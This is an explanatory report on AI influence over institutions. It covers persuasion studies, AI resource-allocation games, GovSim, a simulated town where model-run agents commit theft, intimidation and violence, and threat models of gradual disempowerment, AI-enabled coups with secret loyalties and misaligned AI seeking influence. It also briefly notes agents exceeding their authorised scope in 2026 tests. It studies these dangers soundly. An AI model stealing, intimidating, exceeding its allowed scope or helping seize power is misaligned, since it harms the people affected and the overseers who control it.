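The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Many of them later trained against the AI and saw what it would have written in their own past conversations, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

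The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were poor at recognizing when a persuader had made things up. A campaign could therefore gain from a model that invents facts. The evidence linking accuracy to persuasion is correlational, though, because the researchers did not randomly vary how accurate the claims were.

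In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a professional fundraiser, so the AI could change what people did as well as what they said. The sum was small, and neither effect was detectable at a follow-up about four and a half months later.

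None of these results measures an effect on an election. A lead of five points means five points on a scale of agreement, not 5% of voters changing sides. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI conversations shifted people's voting preferences, but they did not ask their own participants how they would vote. The participants were also paid, and their political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is longer than most voters would spend with a campaign's chatbot.

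The effect on opinions also faded. In September 2026, in most cases about ten months after their conversations, the researchers asked participants again about the policies they had discussed. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. If a campaign could get 2% of the electorate to have one such conversation with the AI, average opinion would move by about a quarter of a point immediately and by 0.04 points after ten months, even if the other side did nothing.

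A campaign could do better by talking to people just before the vote, or many times. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Chatbot companies don't need to find an audience as campaigns do, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This would be one way for cultural influence to pass to AI. Rival campaigns with equal access to the same model could not cancel out the company's influence, because the company would set the limits for both.

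## Experiments in which AI systems set rules or share resources for a group

In the persuasion experiments, AI systems argued about policies that people had written, but in other experiments an AI system has chosen the policy itself, which is the highest level on the scale of control. Governments rarely allow controlled tests of this, so the evidence comes from games that people play for small amounts of money and from simulations without human participants.

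### A redistribution rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained an AI system at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to share out money in a game in a way that most players would vote for. Four people play ten rounds. In each round they receive coins and privately decide how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it among them. One player gets 10 coins a round, and the other three each get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group.

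Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while three poor players each have 2 coins and put in both. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6. The table shows what each player has at the end of the round under three rules that people designed.

| Rule | Researchers' name | Rich player | Each poor player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Strict egalitarian | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Pay by coins put in | Libertarian | 13.0 | 3.2 |
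| Pay by fraction of own coins put in | Liberal egalitarian | 7.5 | 5.0 |

Splitting the fund equally rewards players who contribute little. A coin put into the fund becomes 1.6 coins, but the player who gave it gets back only 0.4, and contributions under this rule fell as the game went on. Paying players in proportion to the coins they contribute removes that problem but preserves the inequality they started with. Paying them according to the fraction of their own coins they contribute helps the poor players, but the rich player in the example ended up with less than the 10 coins she would have had if she had put in nothing. Rich players did not raise their contributions under this rule, which left less to share.

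Training the system on live players would have taken too long, so the researchers built simulated ones. They trained neural networks on data from about 4,000 people in earlier games to predict how many coins a player would put in next. The simulated players also voted, usually for the rule that had paid them more relative to their starting coins. The AI system received each player's starting coins and contributions for the current round and set everyone's share of the fund. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system changes its behaviour to earn a higher score. Over 10,000 training steps, it adjusted its rule to win more votes against the pay-by-fraction rule, which had won a simulated tournament among rules designed by people.

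The researchers then recruited 2,508 new people, who played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule before voting on which to play again for money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against paying by coins and 54.5% against paying by fraction. The AI's rule resembled paying by fraction, except that it gave almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins.

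The narrowest of these wins came mostly from groups with less inequality. The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) shows that when the poor players had only 2 coins each, the AI's rule lost to paying by fraction, with 43.5% of the vote.

The AI also beat human referees, with 62.4% of voters preferring its rule. The referees were 61 former players whom the researchers trained for about an hour and paid £2 for every vote they won. They were less willing than the AI to give the rich player a low payout, and they gave too little to poor players who had put in most of what they had. The referees were motivated amateurs, so this result doesn't show that the AI would beat experts in tax policy.

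### What a majority can do to a minority

Training a system to win votes gives it no incentive to limit the losses of people who are outvoted. A rule that gives three players one extra coin each and takes ten from the fourth should win by three votes to one. Players in these games voted largely in their own interest, and the best predictor of a player's vote was which rule she thought would leave her better off. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest building protections for minorities into the objective. They also say that their results do not support "AI government", in which systems make policy without human intervention.

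The rich player was in the minority but had some protection because the others needed her coins. The researchers trained another version of the system on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When starting coins were unequal, this version paid out mainly to the three poor players. The rich player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less, so even most poor players had reason to dislike the rule. Across all groups, 57.2% of voters preferred the original rule.

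Someone who depends on home care has no such leverage. If a popular rule cuts her hours of care, the majority loses nothing when her health declines. The game also made the poor a majority, which is realistic for income but not for disability, foreign citizenship or rare disease. It therefore provides little evidence of how a vote-seeking system would treat the people who suffered most in Arkansas or the Netherlands.

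### A shared pool that can run out

In the voting game, new coins arrived every round whatever the players did. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, used a pool that players could exhaust. It starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round a planner hands out units to four players, who keep some as earnings and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40%. If *R* is the pool before the round, *E* the total handed out and *C* the total returned, then

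pool after the round = min(200, *R* − *E* + 1.4*C*)

The pool holds steady if players return five-sevenths of what they receive. For example, if the planner hands out all 200 units, 50 to each player, and everyone returns 36, the pool refills and each player can keep 14 units in every round. If one player keeps all 50 and the others still return 36, the pool falls to about 151.

The researchers set the AI planner to maximise the players' total earnings instead of their votes. They had 160 groups play for 40 rounds, with 40 groups under the AI and 40 under each of three simpler rules.

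Equal shares again encouraged players to keep everything, and only 5% of those games ended with all four players still taking part. A proportional rule based each player's share on what she had returned in the previous round. Anyone who returned nothing therefore received nothing in later rounds and could not rejoin. At least one player remained at the end of 60% of these games, but none ended with all four.

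Under the AI planner, 65% of games lasted to the end, a little over half of them with all four players. Total earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, and the players shared them more equally. The planner kept all four players in about 36% of games, only slightly more than the 30% under an even mixture of the equal and proportional rules, but it produced much higher earnings than the mixture.

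The planner also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, after which it made them a generous offer. It was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. In the preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), the researchers describe how they turned this pattern into a formula they could explain to players. The formula mixes equal and proportional shares, and the weight on equal shares is

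*w* = (*R*/200)²²

When the pool is 75% full, *w* is about 0.002, so the shares are almost entirely proportional. At 95% full, *w* is about 0.32, and at 100% everyone gets an equal share.

In one experiment, this formula earned players about as much as the AI planner did. In the next, a retrained planner earned them more but divided the earnings less equally, and players still preferred the formula, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The researchers had explained the formula beforehand in at least one of these experiments, which may account for some of its popularity. Even so, the result is a good argument for using AI to look for a rule that people can then inspect and run without the AI. Koster and colleagues similarly conclude that machine learning could help by "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers".

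All the players in this game shared one pool, which the planner could see. It was still an open question whether such a planner can sustain cooperation when people exchange resources only with their neighbours, according to *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026).

### Language models sharing a lake

The DeepMind planners learned one narrow task from thousands of games. A language model can attempt the same kind of task from written instructions alone, which makes it much easier for an agency to adopt. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models manage a shared resource in a simulation called GovSim.

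Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, each agent privately chooses its catch, then sees what the others took and discusses it with them in writing. The remaining fish double at the end of the month, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses permanently if less than 5 tons are left. The agents survive if the fish last 12 months. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

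When the lake is full, the agents can safely take 50 tons a month, or 10 each. If each takes 12 instead, they leave 40 tons, which double to 80. The next month they leave 20, which double to 40, and in the third month they empty the lake. Each agent has then caught 32 tons, but would have caught 120 over the year by taking 10 a month.

The researchers ran each model 15 times, five times in each scenario. The table converts their percentages into numbers of runs.

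| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months, out of 15 | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Each of the top three models beat the next by only one run, so their order means little. But the gap between them and the models that nearly always failed immediately is too large to be due to chance.

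The failures seem to come more from miscalculation than from greed. In separate tests, models choosing a catch on their own picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and models that were better at calculating the safe limit survived longer. Discussion also helped, because the agents used it mostly to agree on limits. When the researchers removed it from the four best models, the agents overused the resource by 22%.

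Survival also rose by an average of four months when Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They based the sentence on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But it also gave the agents the safe limit, so it may have helped mainly because they no longer had to calculate that limit themselves.

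Cooperation was fragile even in the best model. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that survived fell from 53% to 33%.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones are far better at arithmetic, so the 53% probably no longer reflects what the best models can do. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) cites recent work that makes the games more political by adding elected leaders, sanctions and reputations. It examines whether agents that govern a GovSim commons can change their institutions, or even sacrifice themselves, as the commons collapses.

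### A simulated town with laws and votes

Emergence AI, a start-up in New York, tested newer models in a simulated town called Emergence World. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* describes five versions of the town, each with ten agents in roles such as scientist and engineer. All five versions had the same starting conditions. Four ran on a single model family each (Claude, Gemini, Grok or GPT), and the fifth used a mix of all four families. The agents had to solve problems to earn energy, and any agent that ran out "died" and took no further part.

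The agents could propose laws and vote on them. According to Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), they had more than 120 tools, including some for theft and violence, and the software did not force them to obey the law. The table combines Huxiu's figures with the model versions named in Spider's Web's *Zrobili miasteczko dla botów. Jeden zapomniał, żeby przeżyć* (2026).

| Model in the town | Recorded crimes | Agents left | Length of run |
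|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 15 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 15 days |
| Mixture of the four | 352 | 3 | 15 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 days |

The Gemini and Grok agents both committed about 46 crimes a day, but all the Gemini agents lasted to the end, so crime alone does not explain which towns survived. SAN reports that the Grok agents spent their time attacking one another instead of earning energy. The GPT agents were peaceful but failed because they discussed plans for cooperation and never did the work needed to survive.

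The Claude town had the best results, but its voting offered little protection against a bad law. Its ten agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of fewer than six votes per proposal, and 98% of the votes were in favour. The Gemini agents disagreed much more, with agreement ranging from 55% to 85%. If every proposal passes, the outcome depends on who writes the proposals, and voting will not stop a law that hurts a few members.

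The mixed town is the most relevant to safety testing. Claude agents had committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but they used theft and intimidation when they lived alongside agents running on other models. A company that tests its model only with copies of that model could miss this change in behavior.

These results are weak evidence about the models, because each model was tested in only one town. In a second run, the Grok town might have lasted the full 15 days and the Claude town might have collapsed. The experiment also doesn't rank the companies, because GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' models. The experiment's designers made the town dangerous by supplying the tools for arson and assault, not making the laws binding, and deciding that agents without energy would die. The models then determined how the agents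 used what they had. The deaths were simulated, and they don't predict how many people would die in a real town that used the same software.

### From simulated players to real populations

Simulated players are useful when researchers can check them against real ones. DeepMind's simulated players predicted how new people would behave in the pool game, even under rules absent from their training data. But those people were playing the same short game, for similar stakes, as the people the networks had learned from. No agency has thousands of recorded trials of a country's benefit system under different rules, so an agency that simulated claimants would have to rely on them untested. The language-model towns had no human counterparts to check against.

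The stakes affect which rules are acceptable. The AI planner's practice of cutting people off briefly and then letting them back in worked well in a game where five rounds without units cost a player a little money. A family whose benefits stop for five months may lose its home, and a generous payment in the sixth month will not get it back. In an objective that adds up earnings over the whole game, later earnings offset those lost during the interruption.

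Real people can also organise, whereas players in the pool game could not talk to one another, form a group or sue the planner. Australian welfare recipients brought a class action, and disabled people in Arkansas went to court. Such resistance can expose a bad rule that looks successful in a simulation, but it can also defeat a good rule if the people who lose from it are better organised than those who gain.

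*Law in Silico* (2025) simulates a society in which language models act as legislature, courts and enforcement. The legislature reviews the law at set intervals by looking at cases that agents have brought, so it would miss any harm that no agent takes to court. Coverage denials that American patients don't appeal go uncorrected in a similar way.

The scoring and instructions can shape the results as much as the model does. *NomicLaw* (2025) has language models propose rules for dilemmas about AI and vote on them. A model earns 10 points if its own proposal wins and 5 for a tie, so the game rewards getting a rule adopted, whether or not the rule is good. If the models bargain or flatter one another, they may be doing so because of the points. In GovSim, adding one sentence to the instructions extended survival by four months.

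This sensitivity would be a problem for a government that used a language model to allocate money or care. Replacing the model with a newer version, or rewording its instructions, could change who gets help without any change in the law. The government could catch some of these changes by running the old and new versions on the same past cases and reviewing every case where the results differed. With a fixed formula like the one from the pool experiment, it could calculate the effect of any change before making it.

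## The scenario in which human institutions gradually pass to AI

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI takes over the work those institutions need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gave the idea its name. When a single benefit rule or risk model hurt people, a court, a minister or a newspaper could sometimes stop it. Under this hypothesis, thousands of decisions to replace people with AI, each sensible to whoever makes it, would together leave people unable to stop any of the replacements. Nobody has observed the whole process, so the case for the hypothesis rests on history, economic reasoning and early examples of single steps.

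### The argument and the evidence for it

The argument has five steps:

1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, spending, consent and taxes.
2. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes this need.
3. Managers, officials and customers each have reasons to choose AI, and those who refuse lose ground to those who don't.
4. Losing influence over the economy, culture or the state makes it harder to keep influence over the other two.
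5. Eventually people can't take control back, because they have nothing left that the institutions need.

The argument doesn't require any AI system to rebel or even to malfunction. Every system could do what its operator asked.

Every society so far has needed its people, so the protection this gives them is easy to overlook. A shopper has money to buy coffee mainly because somebody needs her work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of national output, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. Governments have needed people too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their populations for taxes, labour and soldiers.

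The need for people's labour can't be their only protection. Rich countries spend heavily on retired people, most of whom do no paid work, and the disabled people who sued Arkansas won without threatening to withdraw their labour. Votes and legal rights clearly help people whom the economy doesn't need. But those people live among judges, police officers and voters whose work is needed, so their example doesn't show that votes and rights would survive if nobody's work were needed.

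The claim that AI will replace people in nearly all work is a prediction. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but someone has to know which sums to do. The century of stable pay is evidence about machines of that kind. Rising wages would not refute the prediction either, because Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

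There is better evidence that organisations have reasons to replace people. Robodebt's forecast savings depended on keeping officials out of most cases. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for workers, but not for software. Expectations can speed up the change. If students believe that software will soon do translators' work, few will train as translators, and companies will then need the software because there are too few translators to hire. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes civilisation losing control through many local, often rational, decisions to delegate. People sometimes reverse such decisions, as Britain's tax authority did when it restored its early payroll check on child benefit claims.

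The fourth step is a reply to people who expect the state to restrain companies, or public opinion to restrain both. Influence can also flow the other way, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and attitudes. Culture, which here includes beliefs and habits as well as art, used to limit its own harm, because an ideology that ruined its followers lost the people who spread it. AI systems can now spread ideas too, and they survive even if an ideology ruins its human followers.

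An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

The last step has the least evidence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence, in which people may grow richer while the economy increasingly serves other ends, from an absolute loss, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second. If people's incomes doubled but AI-run companies bid for the same land and energy and tripled the price of food, people could afford only two-thirds as much food as before. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does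 not make a loss permanent, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain how all of these would fail.

### How a state could stop needing its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues discuss the state's functions one by one. The table lists them in one order in which an imaginary democracy might automate them over a few decades.

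| Function | What AI takes over | What citizens could rely on before | When they lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Decisions on benefits, permits and inspections | Officials who could bend a rule, refuse or speak out | When staff can no longer override the result |
| Tax | The work that produces most taxable income | Strikes and refusal to pay | When the state can pay its bills without taxing wages |
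| Policing and defence | Surveillance, patrols and the use of force | Officers who might refuse an order | When too few officers remain for a refusal to matter |
| Legislation | Drafting and interpreting laws | Politicians and judges who understood the law | When nobody can check a law without the same AI |

Suppose taxes on wages supply 60% of a state's revenue. If half the workforce strikes for a month, the state loses 2.5% of a year's revenue (0.60 × 0.5 ÷ 12), and much of the economy stops. Once taxes on wages supply only 6% of revenue, the same strike costs the state 0.25%, and production barely slows. The government has no new reason to mistreat people, but it loses less if they strike in response.

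Police and soldiers restrain a government because they can refuse orders and may mutiny if it harms their families. Machines have no families, so replacing police and soldiers with them would remove that reason for mutiny. Better surveillance could also let the state stop a protest before it starts.

In this scenario, elections continue and politicians still sign the laws, but they ask AI systems what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law means. Voters can replace the politicians, but the new ones consult the same systems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests why this reliance would be hard to undo. Once human deliberation looks slow and expensive, institutions delegate more, and people lose the skills they no longer practise and so can't contest the results.

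Elections also depend on the other forms of pressure. A government that loses an election normally leaves because, if it stayed, officials would stop obeying it, soldiers would not defend it, and strikers could shut the country down. At the end of this scenario, none of these pressures remains, and an election result takes effect only if whoever controls the AI systems accepts it.

No government discussed so far is close to that point. Arkansas and Australia took judgement away from nurses and assessors, but both still relied on workers' taxes, human police and human judges. Courts in both places ruled against the government.

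### What oil states show

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, need little tax from their citizens because they live on oil revenue. They use part of the money to keep powerful families and the army loyal, and people who pay little tax take less part in politics. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on tokens (the units of text that language models process), argues that a state funded by taxes on AI capital would lose its incentive to look after its people, as oil states have.

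The paper is wrong to group Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as countries where most people live in abject poverty. Oil money in Saudi Arabia and Oman pays for public jobs, schools and health care. Citizens there have reasonable incomes but little say in government, which resembles the relative loss of influence more than the absolute one.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries relying on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, even after allowing for other differences. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. If institutions that predate oil wealth can survive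 it, today's democracies have better prospects than the Gulf monarchies suggest.

In other respects the comparison is too reassuring. An oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks, and it sells its oil to countries whose economies run on human work. If AI replaced workers everywhere, no such economies would remain. Differences in ownership could make the outcome better or worse than in an oil state. A state usually controls its oil directly, whereas AI profits go first to private companies. Millions of citizens could own shares in those companies and keep some independence from the state, or a few owners could become more powerful than the state.

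A token tax would raise money for people who lose their jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that remedies of this kind can move the problem from the economy to the state. If the government collects the income from AI and hands it out, people depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depends on them.

One way around this is to give people capital instead of a yearly payment, as Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, suggests in rough notes titled *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. The state would use taxes on AI to give everyone money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. A later parliament could repeal that law, but confiscating what everyone owns is probably harder than cutting a yearly payment.

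### Earlier versions of the argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). In its slow part, machine learning makes society much better at achieving goals it can measure, which are not always what people want. The American hospital score that measured spending instead of illness is a small example. In its sudden part, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause a breakdown.

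*TASRA*, a survey by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023), describes companies that automate to work faster and then prefer to trade with other automated companies, which can keep up. If enough companies do this, they form a "production web" that can supply itself. These companies don't need human workers or customers, so they have no business reason to avoid harming them. Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to culture and the state, and their argument doesn't depend on Christiano's assumption that some systems seek influence.

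The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), supplied a useful pair of terms. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when an AI system takes over. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society until some event causes a collapse that it can't recover from. Her "perfect storm" combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, according to the summary by Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*

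Gradual disempowerment is also accumulative, but its warning signs would differ from those in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where institutions become visibly weaker before they fail. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, institutions may work better than ever, with less crime and quicker services, while people lose the ability to direct them.

### Two faster ways to lose the same institutions

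People could also lose control of the state to a small group that uses obedient AI, or to AI systems that pursue aims nobody gave them. Under the categories in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), the first would be misuse and the second misalignment. Gradual disempowerment would be a systemic risk, one that emerges from interactions among many systems and institutions without anyone intending it.

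A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or raise the alarm. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could take their place. A head of state might insist on military systems that obey him personally. Executives at an AI company might build secret loyalties into models that the army later buys. Or a few people might keep exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

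Such a coup would be planned by people who stand to benefit from it, and it could succeed quickly. But like the gradual scenario, it depends on removing people who could refuse orders, so a government that automates its police to save money also makes a coup much easier. Designers could make military systems refuse illegal orders, and outside inspectors could search them for secret loyalties. These measures would obstruct a coup, but would not stop a state from lawfully automating until it no longer needed its citizens.

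AI systems that pursue their own aims fail to obey their operators. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their authorised scope during tests, though none took over an institution. Even if engineers solved this problem completely, gradual disempowerment could still happen, because the harm would come from systems doing what their operators have reason to ask.

### Whether owners and leaders would lose control

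Davidson accepts that most people could gradually lose power, but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if the law let AI systems earn money, they are easy to copy, so their pay could fall to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with formal power over the state would also keep it. Davidson therefore thinks the likely outcome is extreme inequality among humans, which is a serious danger but a different one from all humans losing power.

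He also questions whether the leaders of a few governments and AI companies could lose control against their will. If their AI systems were honest, the leaders would learn of the danger in time, and there are few enough of them to agree on how to avoid it. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

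In an interview, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered the point about ownership with historical examples. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the wealth that industry created. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. These examples show that property and office don't guarantee lasting power. But the aristocrats lost out to manufacturers and the kings to parliaments. In both cases the winners were people, so the examples fit Davidson's prediction at least as well as Duvenaud's.

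Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, around 20 companies in several rival blocs make advanced AI. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, and companies gradually stop selling ones that give unwelcome warnings. People adopt beliefs that excuse what is happening, such as that AI systems deserve to inherit the world. The hundreds of executives and officials who could stop it distrust one another, and they live comfortably enough to have little reason to try. Anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to aims that don't benefit people.

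He found the story coherent but unlikely. Cultures often change radically because older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer in such a future. The story also requires somewhat misaligned AI, and he thinks millions of capable AI researchers would probably have fixed that by then.

A person who owns no shares and holds no office loses her means of pressure whether a thousand people end up in charge or nobody does, so much of this dispute makes little difference to her. The dispute matters more for the chance of recovery, because a thousand rulers can quarrel, die or change their minds.

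### Whether citizens could use AI or resist it

Handing decisions to AI could also give people more control. Davidson argues that trustworthy AI might govern more competently and less selfishly than officials do, and that everyone could have an AI delegate to represent their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their proposed remedies. A delegate could have written Marie Noon's Michigan appeal in minutes when she was ready to give up.

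How much an AI delegate would help depends on who builds it and whether institutions have to respond to it. A delegate can file a perfect appeal, but it can't make an agency answer if no court will enforce the deadline. Companies may also find that flattering delegates sell better than honest ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, also raises the possibility that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone by being faster or more capable, even when the teams' work departs from their human members' values.

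In a critique published in August 2026, Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as if society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters used collective bargaining and a strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI.

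He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union regulates more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of both companies and public debate, so he considers a "global and permanent" loss unlikely. He thinks fear of advanced AI could change society before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". People frightened by a prediction of disempowerment could then act to prevent it.

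Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that a country that gives up the benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence may become poorer and weaker than countries that don't. If countries diverge in this way, the most powerful states could end up being those whose people have the least say. AI would also remove the leverage that people use to resist. The screenwriters' strike worked because studios still needed screenwriters. The machine-breakers, whose work employers needed less, had little lasting effect, as Jedlička concedes. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that the gradual scenario could unfold for years before anyone rebelled.

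His critique is a strong reason to reject the claim that the process is inevitable, but a weaker one to dismiss the danger, because he doesn't specify when resistance would succeed. The argument implies that resistance works best early. Robodebt's victims won while Australia still depended on its workers and had independent courts, and even under those conditions the scheme ran for more than four years.

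A commenter on the forum version of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. Davidson has the same complaint. He asks for examples of how competition would push companies or states to harm people, such as by abandoning food production, and for some estimate of how strong the push would be. Nobody has produced such an estimate. The paper's argument shows that the incentives are worrying, but not that they outweigh law, ownership and the wish to survive.

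Davidson adds that a slow process leaves time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with AI's help. That is true only if people notice the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that control might decline so subtly that no one notices until it is gone.

### Measuring lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for the economy, culture and politics. Each of them could mislead.

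| Measure | What a change might mean | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of national income paid for work | The economy needs people less | The share can also fall because monopolies raise their profits |
| Major business decisions and spending by AI without supervision | Companies need fewer human managers | Companies may define supervision differently |
| Share of popular books, videos and news made mainly by AI | People produce less of their culture | People may have commissioned it and like it |
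| Complexity of laws | Citizens understand less of what governs them | Laws were hard to read before AI |
| Use of AI in courts, policing and policymaking | Officials exercise less judgement | AI may only be advising them |

Most of these measures count how much AI does, but people can hand over a lot of work and still control the results. A more direct test is whether results change when people want them to. The EU's highest court took a similar approach when it judged SCHUFA's credit scores by their effect on lenders' decisions. Auditors could record how often staff override a system, how long an agency takes to correct an error it knows about, and whether spending still shifts after an election. They could also switch a system off for a week to see whether the agency can still do its job. The number of agencies that rely on the same model is also worth tracking, because one fault could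 affect all of them.

For a single person, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal index. It concerns someone who takes advice from an AI system:

disempowerment at time *t* = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(with the adviser at time *t*)]

*V* is how well she can achieve the goals she had at the start. The first term is what she could have achieved with no adviser, and the second is what she can expect to achieve after acting on its advice up to time *t*. If she could have reached 60 points alone and can now expect 50, the index is 10. The index is negative if the advice has helped her. It deliberately leaves out changes in what she wants, so it would not detect an adviser talking her into different goals. Applying it to a whole country would be much harder, because the baseline would be the same country without AI, which nobody can observe.

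Researchers could instead follow many countries over time, which would be informative if Jedlička is right that countries will adopt AI at different speeds. Suppose the share of government revenue that comes from wages falls by half in some countries and stays level in others. The central premise gains support if governments in the first group become slower to correct mistakes and less responsive to elections, while those in the second do not. If both groups respond to their citizens as well as before, people's influence over the state depends less on being needed than Kulveit and colleagues believe.

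## Who is responsible when a system's decision harms people

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot named Diella a place in his new government and the job of reducing corruption in public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. According to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or made a fraud easier, and suggested, "The programmer?" Some philosophers think nobody is responsible for the harm certain systems cause. In Australia, the Netherlands and Arkansas, investigators could name the people who chose the rule the system applied, ignored the warnings or hid the legal advice, but it was harder to make any of them explain their actions or face consequences.

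### Albania's AI "minister"

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella's title is Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, but it has no building, staff or budget of its own, according to Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). Rama has said that his government is handing it only the fast processing of data, not final decisions.

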